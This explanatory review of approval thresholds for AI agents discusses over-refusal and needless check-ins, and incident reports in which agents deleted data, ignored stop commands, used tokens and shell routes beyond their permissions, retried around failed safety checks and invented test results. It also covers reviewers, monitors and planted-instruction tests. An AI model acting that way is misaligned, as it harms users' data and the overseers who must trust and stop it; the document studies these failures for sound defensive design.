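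Telling the model to be careful worked less well than turning thinking on. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues added one sentence telling DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to check the screen for anything unsafe before acting. With thinking off, the sentence lowered the model's harm rate by 22 percentage points and its completion rate on harmless tasks by 5.4 points. By the same calculation, adding the sentence is worthwhile only if one harm outweighs about 240 unfinished tasks, compared with 42 for turning thinking on. With thinking already on, the threshold for adding the sentence was about 120.

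Extra deliberation can also fail to make an agent safer. *MirrorGuard* (2026) compared several safeguards, including one called "Think Twice". In tests with planted instructions, an agent called GUI-Owl was perfectly safe without Think Twice, and adding it cut task success from 30% to zero. When users asked for something harmful, adding it lowered the share of safe runs from 38% to 32%. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), requiring agents to deliberate raised their odds of failure by 10% compared with making it optional. The paper suggests that deliberation drew the agents' attention to the temptation they were meant to resist.

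### Noticing the danger and going ahead

An agent can deliberate, identify the danger and still cause the harm. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues showed models the relevant pages together and asked whether to proceed. With thinking on, the models answered "stop" for 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks and 9% to 15% of the harmless ones. Yet when they acted as agents on the same tasks, they carried out 18% to 51% of the harms, mostly in tasks where they had answered "stop".

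In more than 80% of its harmful runs, the newer DeepSeek model wrote down the conflict before confirming the booking. In one run, it noted that an MRI scan is dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, then booked the scan and reported success. Making the agent think at more steps would not have prevented this, because it had already identified the danger before booking.

Asking the question again just before the final click helped only a little. It cut harmful confirmations by 11.5 percentage points with thinking on and 5.3 with thinking off, and reduced completed harmless tasks by less than 3 points. The check worked better when the warning about the person was on the booking site's record, cutting harmful confirmations by 17 to 27 points. When the agent had read the warning in an email several screens earlier, it answered "stop" only 2% to 14% of the time. An agent that noticed the owner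 of `run_tmp_2` while listing files might likewise have lost track of it by the time it issued the deletion.

Asking an agent whether it should act can get it to refuse a dangerous task with very little extra reasoning, when the danger is plain from the request. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), a model controlling a robot arm received 15 hazardous instructions, such as moving a platter of chocolate to where a cat could reach it. While acting, it refused none of them, and it failed at 11 only because the arm was clumsy. When researchers asked it before the first movement whether it should go ahead, it declined all 15, and it declined none of 15 harmless instructions. The check used a median of 39 tokens (pieces of text), compared with the 35 the model ordinarily used to reason before acting. That ordinary reasoning was mostly about how to carry out the task, so the improvement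 came from asking whether to do it.

### Needless questions to the user

In *SEAM*, Claude Opus 5.5 carried out none of the harmful bookings but ended 20.9% of the harmless tasks without confirming. At these rates, if one task in 1,000 were dangerous, it would stop needlessly about 209 times for each dangerous task it avoided.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and decline or query the other, which differs in a single detail. On average, models went ahead correctly in 80.6% of cases and held back correctly in 59.1%. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead correctly on 76.5% and held back on 79.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.5% and 65.4%. These rates give a d′ of about 1.5 for Opus and 1.7 for Gemini, so the two were about equally good at telling the tasks apart and differed mainly in where they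 set the threshold. (The comparison is approximate, because some failures to go ahead were ordinary mistakes.)

Programming agents face the same trade-off when a request is unclear. According to *CONTRA* (2026), agents that decide for themselves whether to ask often miss necessary questions. An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, writes several versions of a program and asks the user about differences in how they behave. Many of its questions are unnecessary because the versions can differ in ways the user doesn't care about.

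### Thinking only at the risky steps

If deliberation helps only at some steps, the agent needs a way to identify them. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a system that estimates how likely an action is to be wrong and how bad the result would be. The system then lets the action run, verifies it, tries it in a sandbox or asks a person. Of its 20-action runs, 7.0% included a seriously harmful mistake, compared with 14.8% for a system that used the same amount of computation on the actions most likely to be wrong. Slightly fewer of the CASEL system's runs were free of any mistake (47.0% versus 48.8%), because it did less to catch likely but trivial errors.

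In the simulation, verifying every action took about twice as much computation, and serious harm still occurred in 15.5% of runs. But these results depend on the assumption that verification misses 42% of errors, a sandbox 15% and human approval 4%. If reviewers were as inattentive as Anthropic's paid testers, who approved 86% of dangerous commands, verifying an irreversible action would be safer than asking a person, and much of the system's advantage could disappear.

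*AgentGuard* (2026) tested learned guardrails in a working coding agent. Human reviewers found that the guardrails prevented an abnormal action in 129 cases, 100 of them without losing any harmless work. But 55 runs lost some harmless work, mainly because the agent abandoned the rest of the job after a guardrail stopped one part of it. False alarms would do less harm if the agent carried on with the safe parts.

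One weakness of selective deliberation is that the agent has to decide whether a step deserves thought before thinking about it. It can use only what is obvious at that point, such as the name of a command. A command to delete scratch files looks alarming, so it gets careful attention. But in one task in the study by Shayegani and colleagues, the agent had to run a script that tidied up a folder. Agents often chose one of two scripts by its name, without reading it, and that script deleted every file.

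A rough calculation shows how much it can matter which steps the agent thinks about. Suppose half of all dangerous steps look risky and half look routine. The agent thinks about 90% of the risky-looking ones and 10% of the routine-looking ones, and it stops 60% of the dangerous steps it thinks about. It then stops 30% of all dangerous steps. If better reasoning let it stop 90% of those it thinks about, the total would rise to 45%. With the original reasoning, thinking about half of the routine-looking dangerous steps would raise the total almost as much, to 42%.

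Agents may not respond even to obvious signs that a task needs caution, such as when it involves sending an email or deleting a file. Liu and colleagues tested models on tasks they should have declined or queried. The models refused 63% of the tasks that would change something and 62% of those that only asked for information. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

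Training could help agents choose better when to run safety checks. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes an agent that learns to run an explicit safety check at critical steps and skip it at routine ones. But training agents only to save computation could make them choose worse. Cheng and colleagues' method removes reasoning that does not change the agent's next actions. When dangers are rare, nearly all safety checks end in "go ahead" and so change nothing. An agent trained this way on ordinary successful runs could learn to skip the check that would have caught the one dangerous step in 1,000, and its success rate on the benchmarks would barely change.

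### Learning from a developer's past decisions

An agent could learn when a particular user wants it to check in, instead of using the same trigger for everyone. For *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, and 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones. The researchers then built a coding agent, also called Hedwig, that adjusts its check-ins based on the developer's earlier approvals and refusals.

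Hedwig scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the edit, how much of the program it affects, whether it touches security, and how often the developer has refused something similar. If the score is above 0.90, the action runs silently. Between 0.20 and 0.90, it runs, but Hedwig lists it for the developer to review later. Below 0.20, Hedwig stops and requests approval. Each answer shifts the weights a little, so repeated approvals for one part of a project lead to fewer requests there. The developer can withdraw the trust built up on one topic without resetting the rest, and can set fixed rules, such as never writing to a certain folder, that the learned scores cannot override.

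Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small programming tasks with 11 edits in total. They trained Hedwig on invented decisions by a cautious and a permissive developer, and gave Claude Code written instructions describing the same preferences. A language model decided which edits each developer would want to review.

| Developer | Edits needing a check-in | Hedwig | Claude Code |
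|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | Caught 4, plus 2 false alarms | Caught 2, no false alarms |
| Permissive | 0 | 4 false alarms | No false alarms |

Hedwig asked more often in both cases, so the results may partly reflect a lower threshold for asking rather than better judgement. The comparison covers a single run with no real users and leaves out Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts. The edits that needed review were changes to the program's public functions, not dangerous actions. Shukla and colleagues call the evaluation illustrative and argue that a missed check-in is worse than an extra one, which they estimate takes two seconds of the developer's time.

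Hedwig also takes an approval rate of at least 90% as a sign that a developer wants fewer check-ins. If its users approved about 97% of actions, as Claude Code's do, most would reach that threshold, including those who approved because they were tired. Hedwig keeps some checks, such as those on security-sensitive files, but it does not yet account for whether a change is reversible. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, ignoring reversibility more than doubled the share of runs with serious harm.

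## Case reports of dangerous steps that got through

Researchers invented most of the tasks in the tests so far. Case reports describe harm that agents did in people's real work, sometimes in enough detail to judge whether a stricter check would have prevented it.

### 290 reports of lost, altered and leaked files

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Shawn Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were issues filed on GitHub, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US database of software vulnerabilities. Claude Code accounted for 97 reports, Codex for 61 and Cursor for 37. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, then reviewed its work.

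Only 158 of the reports describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a flaw without showing that it caused harm. In the first two groups, agents most often overwrote files (44%) or deleted them (39%), and 17% of cases were leaks of secrets such as passwords. Where the researchers could tell whether the user recovered, the damage was permanent in 40% of cases. This includes 23% where the user lost everything affected and 17% where they lost only part of it, such as work not yet saved to version control. Users could undo the damage easily in 31% of cases and with a lot of effort in 29%.

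The agent often did not help in spotting the problem. In 68% of cases where its reaction was known, it continued as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account, for instance by inventing test results.

| Cause | Reports (a report can have several) |
|---|---|
| A safeguard in the agent's software failed | 147 |
| The model took an action that did not match the user's intent | 130 |
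| The permission rules did not suit the task | 130 |
| The user had automatic approval on | 80 |
| The model did not follow an instruction from the user | 56 |
| The user approved a prompt that did not reveal the command's effect | 31 |
| The model followed an attacker's planted instructions | 21 |

At least one of the two causes involving the user's approval appears in 105 reports, and both appear in six. A lower threshold for asking the user would probably not have helped by itself in any of the 105, because no prompt appears at any threshold when automatic approval is on, and in the other cases the agent had already asked. It might have helped in some of the remaining 185.

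Strict rules also caused some of the damage. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. OpenAI warns about this sequence, though a single case cannot show how common it is.

### An approval instruction that the agent lost

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. The same instruction had worked on a small "toy" inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the record of a long session to make room. In a post that Willison quotes, Yue said compaction had lost her original instruction.

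The agent began deleting emails. At 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 pm, Yue told it to stop, but it kept running commands. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails and that Yue had to intervene physically because her remote commands had no effect.

Yue had asked for the strictest threshold, approval before every action. But she set it only in the conversation, so once compaction removed her instruction, no permission prompt stopped the agent from acting without approval. A more strongly worded instruction could have been lost in the same way. A permission setting enforced by the software would have survived compaction and prompted Yue before the first deletion. She was expecting a list of suggestions, so she would almost certainly have refused.

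The lost instruction may not be the whole explanation. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one. Lost instructions did play a part in 28 of the 290 reports, so hers was not an isolated case. Her trial run could not have exposed the problem because a small inbox never triggers compaction, and an agent's record on easy tasks is poor evidence about failures that occur only in long ones.

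### A production database deleted during routine work

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, reported that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it (Crane, 2026, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). He wrote that the deletion took nine seconds and a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to April 24, 2026.

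The agent had been doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. According to a summary of Crane's account on bubbles.town, the agent tried to fix a mismatch in its login details by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token, a code that gives software access to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but Railway's system also accepted it for deleting production data, without requiring confirmation. Railway kept the backups in the same volume, so they were lost too.

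Accounts differ on the damage and on who was at fault. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes the loss of months of data and a 30-hour outage. But Crane later said Railway had recovered the more recent data, according to the Australian Computer Society's *Gone in 9 Seconds*. When critics accused PocketOS of giving the agent too much access, Crane replied that the agent had found the access on its own. Both could be true, since someone had left a powerful token where the agent could read it.

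It is unclear which of Cursor's run modes was on, but evidently no check stopped the call. A prompt just before the deletion would probably have worked, because the task did not involve deleting anything. But a detector would have had to recognise a deletion inside a web request to a cloud provider, which is harder than recognising `rm`. Reading the file that contained the token earlier had looked like ordinary searching, and a threshold low enough to stop it would interrupt almost every task. A token that worked only for web addresses would have prevented the loss without any prompt, and a recent backup stored elsewhere would have limited it.

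Crane also published what he called a written confession, in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. If the list was accurate, the agent, unlike Yue's agent, still had its rules and broke them anyway. But a model's later explanation is weak evidence about why it acted, because it may produce a plausible account when asked.

### A clean-up that reached the live files

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar covered the post, which has since been deleted, in *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss, according to a Russian report, *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026).

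The developer was repairing software that analyses stock options and had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), ten of the eleven jobs went well. The last was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing.

The agent found that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so it wrote a new script that deleted the old mirror first. The old mirror contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but link to folders elsewhere on the disk. The script followed these links and emptied the real folders. Antipov reports that it deleted 55,550 files, only 7,332 of which belonged to the old mirror. It also damaged the project's local version history, and the developer had no current copy on another server. The agent reported the damage after the script had finished.

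The published accounts do not say which permission setting was in use or mention any check that fired. Anthropic had made its automatic reviewer the default on individual and team plans the month before, so the reviewer may have been on, in which case it presumably allowed the command. Antipov adds that Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not work on Windows without an extra Linux layer.

A stricter threshold would have helped only if the developer had read the new script closely and thought about the junctions. The developer wanted the old mirror gone, so a prompt about deleting it would have looked correct. A preview of the files would have been more useful because it would have shown a total more than seven times too high.

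Another developer normally ran clean-up scripts in preview mode before running them for real, but Codex skipped the preview, dev.ua reports. It ran the script on a test database, but the script could also reach the live storage because the developer had left working access to it on the same machine. By the time the developer stopped the script, user data was gone.

### Approval given, switched off or never requested

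Dangerous steps sometimes get through even when the agent asks first. In April 2026, Gaubert, who works at the software company Mergify, described one such case in *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees*. Gaubert had asked Claude Code to remove one outdated worktree, a separate working folder for a single task. Thirty seconds later, all 29 active worktrees were gone, along with every change not yet committed to version control. Gaubert had rubber-stamped the agent's suggestion to clean up.

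Git, the version-control program, normally blocks the removal of a worktree that contains uncommitted changes. The agent had used the `--force` option, which overrides this check. By approving the clean-up, Gaubert let the agent bypass a second safeguard that would have protected the work. A prompt that listed the folders and their uncommitted changes might have helped, but asking more often would not have.

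In July 2026, the investor Matt Shumer reported that Codex had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory during a clean-up. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* attributes the command to a helper agent that was doing review work and got a folder's location wrong. OpenAI investigated a handful of similar reports. In a statement that Willison quotes, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering on Codex, said these deletions most commonly happened with full access on and both the sandbox and automatic review off. The model tried to change the setting that stores the home directory's location so that it could use a temporary folder, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. OpenAI called such incidents rare and "honest mistakes", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*.

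Almost any working check would have caught these deletions. Codex's default sandbox would have blocked them, and deleting an entire home directory is among the easiest commands to recognise as dangerous. The deletions got through because the users had chosen full access. These cases are therefore relevant to how many people turn checks off and whether strict checks lead them to do so, but the reports don't include these users' reasons.

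An approval check can also fail to trigger when it is turned on. In *Codex overwrote months of my local project work*, a user on OpenAI's forum described losing code that existed only on one computer when Codex replaced it with an old version. The user says they never approved the change and had trusted a mode that asks for approval before unsafe actions, expecting it "to stop exactly this type of thing". Codex may have treated the overwrite as an ordinary workspace edit, which needs no approval.

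A stricter check could well have saved the work here, because the user would have had good reason to refuse. But a prompt before every edit would constantly interrupt a coding agent. A rule that asked for approval only before replacing files with no saved copy would have caught the same danger with far fewer prompts.

### Two alarms that people passed over

In two well-known cases from 2013, the detector worked and people did not act on its warning.

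The first case took place at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where a 16-year-old patient received 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one. Robert Wachter, a doctor at UCSF, reconstructs the case in *The Digital Doctor* (2015). The drug was trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the same antibiotic as in the Strom trial. A doctor typed 160, meaning milligrams, into a field that the software read as milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The software therefore multiplied the dose by the patient's weight, about 39 kilograms.

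In one medical case, a doctor clicked past a software warning about an overdose, and a pharmacist dismissed another. A robot then packed the tablets. A nurse thought the number of tablets was strange, but the bar-code scanner confirmed that it matched the order. The patient took all the tablets, had a seizure and survived.

Both the doctor and the pharmacist were used to alerts that did not matter, and this one did not make clear how extreme the dose was. Approval fatigue is therefore a plausible explanation, but Wachter also describes a confusing screen and people who trusted that someone else, or a machine, had already checked.

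In late 2013, attackers stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the US retailer Target. *Missed Alarms and 40 Million Stolen Credit Card Numbers*, a 2014 Bloomberg Businessweek investigation, found that Target's new detection software had flagged the attackers' malware on November 30, before the card data left the company's network. Staff in Bangalore passed the alert to the security team in Minneapolis, which did not act on it. Target later said its team had evaluated the activity and decided it did not need immediate follow-up.

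If successful attacks are as rare among a team's alerts as they were at the supercomputing centre, an analyst who dismisses any one alert will nearly always be right. The decision to dismiss this alert looks careless now because everyone knows it was real.

Lowering the threshold could not have helped in either case, since the alarm had already gone off. Raising it might have helped if people had looked harder at the fewer alarms that remained, but neither case is enough to show that. An automatic block would have been more reliable. Target's software could delete malware automatically, but the security team had turned that function off. According to Wachter, UCSF had chosen not to make its software refuse very large doses, because some patients were in studies that called for unusual doses. Under the decision rule with two thresholds, software should refuse outright a dose 39 times too high,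 with a slower route for the rare patient who needs it.

### Why cases cannot give rates

Case reports contain many misses but almost no false alarms or caught dangers, because people are likely to post about losing 48,000 files but not about taking two seconds to approve a harmless command or refusing a bad one. Anyone who used these reports alone to set the risk threshold for asking for approval would keep lowering it, since each report describes a loss that another prompt might have prevented and none includes the prompts that would have achieved nothing.

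The same bias affects the figures within a collection of reports. A user who restores a file in ten seconds has little reason to write about it, so the true share of permanent harm is probably below 40%. Leaks are probably more common than the reports suggest, because a victim may never discover one. In 8% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell, the affected user did not know about the harm, and security researchers reported it.

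Some reports may also be wrong. In December 2025, a user claimed that Claude Code had wiped their Mac, but several people in the discussion *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac* doubted that it had happened. Most of these reports rest on one person's account, and that person may not know exactly what the agent did or may not want to mention a setting they had changed.

A single case can still show that something is possible. Yue's inbox incident shows that an approval instruction can disappear from a long session. But to estimate how often this happens, researchers would need to know how many long sessions kept their instructions, and people don't post about those sessions.

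Reporting bias could greatly distort the apparent risk of automatic approval. Automatic approval was on in 28% of the 290 reports, and about 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, which turns the prompts off. Setting aside that the reports cover other agents and an earlier period, these figures would imply that harm is about 1.1 times as likely with the prompts off. But people who have turned off a safety check may expect ridicule and keep quiet. If they were half as likely to report a loss, the true ratio would be about 2.3. If they were twice as likely to report one, perhaps because they lost more, it would be about 0.6, and bypass mode would look safer than answering the prompts.

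## Designs that reduce both kinds of error

In several of these cases, a safeguard such as a backup stored elsewhere or a preview of the files would have prevented the loss without another approval prompt. Adjusting the threshold for asking approval trades missed dangerous steps against false alarms only if the rest of the system stays the same. Developers can also make mistakes easier to undo, make false alarms less disruptive, or give the person or system deciding whether to proceed better evidence.

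### Holding changes until the user accepts them

The researchers who collected the 290 reports also built YoloFS, a file system that makes an agent's changes provisional. As *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* explains, YoloFS records each edit or deletion separately and leaves the original file untouched, while the agent sees the files as if the change had gone through. At the end of the session, the user gets a list of everything the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, then commits the changes to the real disk, which the agent cannot do itself, or discards them.

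YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed. If something looks wrong, the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. Git can also undo changes, but it tracks only selected files within a project, and an agent can delete the Git history.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a program meant to check code for errors deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user first in one. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it treated the damage as part of the job. For example, one script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which the agent considered normal when deploying software. YoloFS still held those changes back,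 so a user could have rejected them.

No users took part, so it is unclear how much of the damage that the agent accepted they would have rejected. If they rejected 14% of it, agent and user together would stop about 77% of all the damage. If they rejected 60%, the total would be 89%. These figures are rough, since the agent's rate of eight out of 11 has a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 94%. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file stood out, whereas a real build can change thousands of files.

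A second test used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. A program answered every prompt with "allow".

| Where the files were | Tasks completed: YoloFS / Claude Code alone | Prompts per task: YoloFS / Claude Code alone |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the project | 100% / 100% | 0 / 0.8 |
| Outside the project | 100% / 97% | 0.9 / 1.1 |
| Reached through a link | 95% / 95% | 0.8 / 1.0 |
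| All tasks | 99% / 98% | 0.4 / 0.9 |

Most of the reduction in prompts came from inside the project, where YoloFS never needed to request permission. Codex also averaged 0.4 prompts, because its sandbox lets it write freely within the project, but it doesn't hold those changes back for review. The prompt count excludes YoloFS's final review, which takes time and could become as automatic as clicking "allow". YoloFS itself adds little delay (3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files), but it runs only on Linux.

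In the threshold formula, undo lowers M, the cost of a miss. Suppose reversing a mistake costs as much as two false alarms, and users notice 90% of mistakes before committing the changes. A miss that would have cost 50F then costs 6.8F on average, and the best threshold with a perfect reviewer rises from 2% to about 13%. For a miss that would have cost 2,400F, the threshold rises only from 0.04% to 0.4%, because the unnoticed 10% still adds 240F to the average cost.

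Restoring a file cannot undo some actions, such as reading a password and sending it to someone. YoloFS therefore prompts the user before the agent reads files in sensitive places, such as the user's home directory. For example, an agent might build a project containing a malicious component that tries to read the user's private login key. The build command looks harmless, but YoloFS pauses the attempt to read the key and names the file in its prompt. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS blocks the read.

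YoloFS also cannot reverse sent emails, payments or calls to a cloud provider, because they do not change local files. It could not have reversed the call that deleted PocketOS's database.

### Letting a blocked agent try again

According to Anthropic, when Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocks a harmless action, the mistake adds a single retry, because the agent usually finds an alternative. The refusal includes an instruction not to work around the block. If the blocks continue while Claude Code is running in the background and has nobody to ask, it stops.

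A check can be stricter when its false alarms do less harm. If a false alarm leads to a ten-second retry instead of a one-minute prompt, F falls to a sixth. A miss that is 50 times as bad as a prompt is 300 times as bad as a retry, so the threshold for blocking falls from 2% to about 0.3%.

However, retrying helps only if a safer route exists, and the agent may choose a more dangerous one. In one incident from Anthropic's log, a command to release software failed a safety check, and the agent retried with an option that skipped the check. Anthropic also reports that after an upload to an internal drive failed, an agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the reviewer blocked the attempt. The initial failure in both incidents was not a block by the reviewer, but an agent could respond to a block in the same way. In 77 of the 290 reports, shell commands bypassed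 restrictions that applied to the agent's built-in tools. For example, some agents that could not open a file with the built-in reader printed it with the command `cat`.

Each retry also gives a dangerous action another chance to get through. If the reviewer missed 17% of dangerous actions, and its errors were independent, an agent that made three dangerous attempts would get at least one through about 43% of the time. Real attempts resemble one another, so the reviewer may well catch all of them or none. But the risk is a good reason to stop the agent after a few blocked attempts.

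### Sorting actions by severity

Hospitals have tried treating severe and minor warnings differently. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared 71,350 alerts at two academic medical centres that used the same service to detect drug interactions. One centre displayed alerts differently according to severity and blocked the most dangerous combinations, while the other did not distinguish alerts by severity.

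Clinicians at the centre with tiers complied with all of the most severe alerts because they had no choice, compared with 34% at the other centre. Compliance with moderately severe alerts is better evidence of their behaviour, and it was 29% at the centre with tiers and 10% at the other. This suggests that sorting alerts helps people take the important ones seriously, but the two centres may have differed in other ways. Some of the extra compliance may also have been wrong, since a clinician who follows an alert can drop a drug that the patient needs.

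Removing minor alerts without changing how the rest look seems to do much less. In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center stopped showing drug-interaction alerts of intermediate severity. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compared the five months before and after. Among orders that set off a single alert, interaction alerts fell from 19,217 to 4,461. The share that clinicians accepted rose from 2.1% to 3.9%, but the number they accepted fell from 398 to 175, one fewer for every 66 alerts removed.

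Clinicians may not have become more attentive. If they had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones, the combined rate before the change would also have been about 2.1%. Their acceptance rate for duplicate-drug alerts stayed at 7.7%. The remaining alerts still appeared at the end of the ordering process, and when an order triggered several, they appeared together in one window in identical type.

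For coding agents, sorting by severity can mean letting some actions run, sending others for review and always refusing a few. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes rules like these for the company's own staff. Codex can run common harmless commands, such as viewing a proposed code change, even outside the sandbox. It can reach expected websites but needs approval for unfamiliar ones, and it can never reach the text-sharing site pastebin.com. OpenAI has not published error rates for these rules combined with its automatic reviewer.

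A list of forbidden actions works only if a reviewer or a hurried user cannot override it. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, a developer's exception can override a company's ordinary block rule. A company that wants a firm limit has to use a separate setting, which blocks the action before the reviewer sees it. Anthropic's ban on approving data leaks is less absolute, because a user can still leave automatic mode or run the command themselves. The delayed treatments in the warfarin trial show why people may need a way around a block.

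Such lists also fail if they describe commands instead of effects. A rule against `rm` does not stop an agent from deleting files with `unlink`, `find -delete` or a line of Python. Claude Code comes with about 150 command rules and Codex with 120, yet 52 of the 290 reports involved filters that checked a command's text and missed its effect. A rule that protects a particular folder is harder to evade, because it applies to every command the agent might use.

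### Showing what an action would do

In the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved the fewest malicious requests when the screen focused on the consequence of the action. This screen quoted the user's original restriction and named the exact file and recipient. It also combined the earlier steps into a single statement that the attachment came from raw invoice data and the agent was about to send it to the auditor. The reviewer could open the record of each step and had to decide whether the result broke the restriction.

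People who used this screen understood the requests better, answering 82% of comprehension questions correctly compared with 57% for the short prompt. They also found the work harder, rating it 43 on a workload questionnaire compared with 27. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, the screen was no better than a plain log of the same facts. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each.

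To produce the statement, a monitor has to track where each file's contents came from. It records the agent's tool calls directly, because the agent's own account might be wrong. When the agent writes a file, the monitor treats the file as possibly containing anything the agent used to make it. The monitor then compares the proposed action with the user's restriction and classifies the action as allowed, a violation or unknown.

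Hossain and colleagues removed parts of the monitor to see which ones mattered:

| Version of the monitor | Multi-step violations caught (of 80) | Harmless actions flagged (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69 | 5 |
| Without links between files and their sources | 48 | 6 |
| Without a memory of earlier steps | 16 | 3 |
| Without the user's restriction | 30 | 15 |

Without the user's restriction, the monitor missed more violations and also raised more false alarms. Its d′ fell from about 2.8 to 0.8. Changing the threshold could not have made up for the missing information.

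The monitor can also block actions itself. In tests with two small open models, blocking cut the number of malicious runs that did harm from 52 of 120 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other, but each model completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. If one run in 1,000 were malicious, blocking would be worthwhile as long as one harm outweighed about 80 to 90 unfinished tasks. When the monitor could see only some of the agent's activity and blocked everything it was unsure about, one harm had to outweigh about 270. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing.

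People might also trust a confident summary that is wrong. Hossain and colleagues did not test this, but they call for a study that deliberately shows reviewers false or incomplete summaries.

Describing effects could also make allow rules safer. When a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, it wrote a multi-line script and offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can edit any file. YoloFS prompts the user about the file instead, so answering "don't ask again" gives permission for that location only.

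### Whether a model should approve actions by default

Anthropic bases its case for making its reviewer the default on how people actually use prompts. It says the reviewer matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, and in late October 2026 it announced plans to extend the default to most Claude apps. But in March it wrote that switching is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The default doesn't distinguish careful users from others, so careful users have to know when to switch it off.

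Anthropic also commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to test coding agents with planted instructions. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the reviewer on. Most of this resistance came from the models themselves, since only 0.09% of attacks worked on Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode. Automatic review made a larger difference for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting the attack success rate from 19.0% with full access to 5.8%. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer, which could change that result.

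Willison prefers automatic review to constant approval prompts, but notes that it still let some dangerous commands through in Anthropic's own study. He would also like more independent confirmation of the results on planted instructions. He worries that a software package's instructions could tell the agent to download some files with a program that secretly steals data before running the tests. This would look like ordinary setup advice, and he does not see how any reviewer could catch the theft.

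When Anthropic launched the reviewer in March, Willison objected that protections that rely on AI are not deterministic, so the same attack might fail once and succeed the next time. Willison preferred a sandbox, switched on by default, with fixed limits on files and network connections. That would stop the malicious download from sending data out, provided the sandbox blocked its destination. In 41 of the 290 reports, however, the sandbox either blocked legitimate tasks such as running tests or left valuable files exposed. Repeated offers to run failed commands outside the sandbox also push users to turn it off.

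In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) want developers to design oversight around the limits of human attention. They argue that supervising agents weakens the skills that supervision requires, because people who mostly approve get little practice at judging. They also warn of a feedback loop in which agents trained on the approvals of tired users may learn to produce confident plans that are easy to approve without careful review.

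Their proposals include asking people to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, and letting them review related actions in batches. Employers would schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. Employers would also plant known errors, called canaries, to check whether reviewers are still paying attention.

Canaries could make reviewers see apparent dangers more often. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who answers 50 a day sees a real danger about once every 20 working days. Adding one canary a day would make apparent dangers about 20 times as common. It would also measure e, though slowly. A reviewer who caught 10 of 20 canaries in a month could have a true catch rate anywhere from 27% to 73%.

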